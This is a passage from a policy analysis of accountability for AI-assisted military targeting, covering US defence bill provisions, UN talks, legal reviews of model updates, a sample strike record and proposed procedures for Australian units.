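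Britain's wider policy also refers to "meaningful human control", achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". The term "context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary with the situation. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for meaningful human control in a joint statement to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons.

Australia's policy is more specific than the others about who is accountable, because it requires Accountable Officers. But these officers could know they are accountable without knowing what standard an inquiry would apply to them.

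### The Senate's defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy. The draft's sections on AI largely follow a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI where practicable, under continuous and rigorous human oversight.

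The committee took the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" from Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his aim as keeping people in authority over lethal force. The table lists the requirements in the committee's draft, as Liang describes them, and how each could help an investigator.

| Provision | Requirement | Use after a wrongful strike |
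|---|---|---|
| Ultimate human responsibility | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise it over the use of force | Prevents anyone from blaming the software alone |
| Means of intervention | Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control | Shows whether somebody could have prevented the attack |
| Monitoring | Controllers must receive adequate data | Shows what they could have noticed |
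| Records of target selection | The system must keep the data and logic behind its choice of targets | Helps to trace an error to its origin |
| Testing | Systems must work in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy | Shows whether the Pentagon should have known of a fault |
| Incident repository | The Pentagon must track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Shows whether the same fault had appeared before |

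The wording on human responsibility is the weakest part. It requires a system to enable people to exercise responsibility, so a system can comply even if its users never do. It also doesn't specify which of them is responsible. Kelly's own bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), defines the use of force as applying kinetic force to a target, which seems to exclude a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital's power.

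Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the *HALO Act* (2026), addresses responsibility more directly, with a clause on accountable individuals for each system. It covers weapons that use AI to generate, rank or recommend targets as well as to attack them. If an armed force names someone responsible for each system before using it, investigators at least know whom to question first.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the committee's draft would essentially ban AI from applying lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would write the directive's vague phrase into law. The requirements for supervision and intervention make the phrase more precise, but they do not specify how much time or evidence a person needs.

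The provisions on testing and incidents could do more, if the Pentagon has the staff to carry them out. The draft assigns testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The incident repository depends on people reporting near misses that nobody else may have noticed, and they may keep quiet if a report could end their careers. US civil aviation has long had the same problem, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A military version could offer similar protection to people who report near misses, without extending it to incidents that cause deaths.

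On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for a bill that had not yet become law. The text was based on the committee's own draft and the version the House had passed in July. Both chambers published versions that day, and the headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) indicates that differences remained.

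The House text is the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). None of the section headings in its first two titles, on procurement and research, mentions human responsibility, target-selection records or an incident repository. The closest concern autonomy requirements for unmanned ships and a trial of data-security software for AI systems. The Senate's provisions could still appear in a later title, so their absence from these headings does not show that negotiators dropped them. An earlier draft from a House Armed Services Committee subcommittee put its own AI provisions in Title XV. They included a programme for reporting AI incidents and an update of policy on autonomous systems. Incident reporting therefore had support in both chambers, which may give it the best chance of becoming law.

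Congress enacted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for 2026, by the Institute for Law & AI's count, including one for a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses. Such an assessment could show that a model was unfit for its task, but it would not settle who should answer for a particular strike. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to add stronger safeguards in the 2027 act.

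### What governments have agreed at the United Nations

In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This principle applies to a weapon's entire life cycle, which gives some support to the view that developers and buyers should be held accountable along with commanders.

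The principles are not legally binding. Under this one, an officer cannot blame the software, but she can still blame the analyst, the supplier or the colonel who set the deadline.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The governments decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text that all the others accept. Because the talks concern autonomous weapons, any resulting rules may not cover software that only recommends targets.

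### When a model update needs a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to carry out a legal review to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This works well for a rifle, which will behave much the same ten years later, but less well for an AI model, which may be replaced within months.

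The Cove reports that Australia's policy commits its forces to a review when they acquire a system. Scholars are still debating whether decision-support software needs another review when someone updates, retrains or replaces the model. The article cites work by Klaudia Klonowska on reviewing decision-support systems and by Damian Copeland on AI as a method of warfare.

Part of the dispute is whether Article 36 covers such software. A program that determines which buildings an officer will consider has more influence over who dies than many weapons do. Maps and binoculars also influence attacks, but they don't go through legal review. It seems reasonable to review software that selects or ranks targets, and to exempt software that only displays what people have already chosen.

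The Cove suggests that Australia publish a rule for when a change to a model requires a new legal review. Repeating the full review after every update would be impractical if new versions arrive every month, but without any further review the original approval would become meaningless, because it would cover a model no longer in use.

Such a trigger could use automated tests. Suppose an army keeps 1,140 labelled images of schools, clinics and other civilian buildings. The old version of a model wrongly marks 23 (2%) of them as military, and the new version wrongly marks 46 (4%). A difference that large is unlikely to be chance by the usual statistical standards, so the update would go to the lawyers. If the results stayed the same or improved, engineers could install the update and record the test.

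The tests would catch only the kinds of error the images represent. A completely different model could fail in ways nobody thought to test, so it should have a full review even if it scores better. The Pentagon's move away from Claude is an example of this kind of model change.

### A sample strike record

Suppose an army attacks a clinic that its database still lists as an ammunition store. The invented record below contains the items an investigator would need to trace the mistake.

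| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Building 14, "ammunition store" |
| Data source and date | Target database; entry created June 2014, last confirmed by a person February 2017 |
| Newest image opened | August 2018 |
| Model version | Ranking model 4.2, installed 24 April 2026; last test of the whole chain used version 4.1 |
| Confidence score | 0.94, calculated from the database entry and the 2018 image |
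| Warnings displayed | None |
| Objections | Sergeant C, 3 May 2026, 08:40: "That wall is new. Can we get a current image?" Major D closed the objection at 08:52 without giving a reason |
| Reviewer | Captain A, intelligence |
| Time spent | 90 seconds, from 09:12:10 to 09:13:40 |
| Approver | Colonel B, 09:20 |

An investigator could see within minutes that nobody had confirmed the entry for nine years and that the newest image was nearly eight years old. The confidence score added little information, because the model had calculated it from the same old material.

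The record would also let the investigator ask Major D why the sergeant's request went no further, the integrator why nobody had retested the chain with version 4.2, and Colonel B whose decision it was to allow only 90 seconds for a review. If Captain A's approval were the only thing on file, she would probably take most of the blame.

The public still cannot tell whether commanders in the Minab strike bypassed warnings about old data or users saw no warnings. Records of any warnings and objections could have settled this on the day of the strike.

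### What the record would leave out

The score of 0.94 does not show why the model ranked the building so highly. If the army keeps version 4.2 and the data it used, engineers can run the model again and change one input at a time. If the score falls to 0.31 without the database label, they know the label mattered a great deal. But this still does not give them a reason that Colonel B could have weighed before the attack. The Senate draft's requirement for records of a system's "logic" has this problem wherever a neural network chooses the targets.

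The score's meaning is also unclear. It might be the estimated chance that the building was an ammunition store, or only a measure of how closely the building resembled ammunition stores in the training data. Neither measures the chance that an attack would be lawful. An army should record what a score means when it installs the model, so that investigators don't have to work it out later.

The record cannot establish whether Captain A could have known better. It shows that she opened no recent image, but not whether one existed or whether she was allowed to see it. If she could have opened last week's image with one click, she was careless, but if getting it took six hours and Colonel B wanted an answer in ten minutes, the fault was mainly the colonel's.

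The army could record more, such as the deadline, the number of targets waiting and any newer images in other systems. But a log showing that a window was open for 90 seconds wouldn't show what the captain read or understood, so investigators would still have to interview her. They would also have to interview people the records don't name, because a blank space for objections may mean that nobody had doubts or that nobody dared to write them down.

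### Five procedures for Australian units

The Cove proposes five procedures that Australian units could adapt and try before their next exercise. They are drafts for discussion, not official doctrine.

- Call and response: the operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and any flag about the data. The commander acknowledges each item before authorising a strike. If time is short, the commander signs a checklist instead.
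- Bias flag: staff mark a recommendation if the origin of the training data is unknown, a partner supplied it, or somebody has recently updated the model. The flag does not stop the strike, but it requires more documentation and can trigger a later review.
- Second pair of eyes: for the second approval of high-risk strikes, the unit sets the threshold, the second person's rank and how much delay is acceptable.
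- Legal script: the legal officer first asks for evidence independent of the AI, then whether the expected harm is proportionate, where the data came from, and whether Australia's own rules of engagement allow the strike. The last question is what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
- Review after the strike: the unit records the model, its confidence score, the evidence that staff used to verify the target and any flags. Higher headquarters combine these records and use them to improve doctrine.

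The call and response could help a commander notice that the model had changed, but hearing "point nine four" might also make a doubtful target sound more certain. In the clinic example, the bias flag would probably appear because version 4.2 was only nine days old. If the army had kept version 4.1, there might have been no flag, since the suggested categories do not include old data about the target. A unit that adopts the procedure should add that category.

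The first question in the legal script is the most likely to save the clinic, because the legal officer would learn from it that the army had no current evidence apart from the model's score. But this would prevent the attack only if the commander treated a bad answer as a reason to stop, and the draft leaves that to the commander's judgement.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes building such checks into the software. Every AI system would be registered to an identified legal person, and its authority would be written in a form that software can apply. Before the system acts, the software would check whether the action falls within that authority, then allow it, block it or refer it to a person, and record the result. Authority over a drone could lapse at a set limit if the connection failed.

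An automatic block would not depend on an officer remembering a checklist. It works well for a limit such as "no target without confirmation this year", but no one can write such a rule for judging whether expected harm is excessive. The proposal still needs testing in practice.

### Speed, secrecy and paper compliance

The most immediate objection is that nobody has time to ask and answer all five questions. In the scenario from The Cove, the commander has 90 seconds and the legal officer has 30. The legal officer would have six seconds per question, which is too little for a serious answer.

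Much of the work could happen earlier, however. In the same scenario, a partner's intelligence staff had spent 16 hours studying the target. Legal officers could have used part of that time to ask where the data came from and which rules of engagement applied, leaving the final 90 seconds to check whether anything had changed.

Keeping the record need not take long, because software can fill in dates, versions, scores and names. If staff spent 30 seconds per target typing objections or reasons, 1,000 targets in a day would take a little over eight hours of their combined time. Storing 50 megabytes for each of the 13,000 targets struck in the war with Iran would take about 650 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary computer drive. Troops under fire may have to complete some entries afterwards, but that exception should not cover targets from a list prepared days earlier.

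Secrecy makes it hard to compile and share full strike records. A record can reveal how an army finds its enemies, and allies may refuse to share details of their models. An army could give the full record to investigators with security clearance and publish only totals. If a partner withholds the date or source of its evidence, the record should show this, so that a commander who accepts the target knows what is missing.

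This would protect secrets, but families would have to trust people they cannot question. To make tampering easier to detect, the army could publish a digital fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. A court that later obtained the records could confirm that they were the originals. The fingerprint would not reveal an entry that was false from the start, and it would be useless if no court or parliament ever obtained the records.

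The third objection is that staff may fill in every box without doing the checks. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report from the Government Accountability Office in which officials acknowledged that AI projects did not always follow the guidelines closely. The projects surveyed included software for recognising targets. *Law at the Speed of AI* uses the term "policy washing" for organisations that adopt an AI policy and do not carry it out.

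Comparing many records can help auditors detect approvals given without real review. Reviews that all last exactly the minimum time are suspicious, and so is a long run without objections. Suppose 2% of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers notice half of those. Then 1,000 records should contain about ten objections. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding none is less than 1 in 20,000. A headquarters that reports 1,000 targets and no objections may have unusually good data, but an auditor should first check whether anyone was really reviewing the targets.
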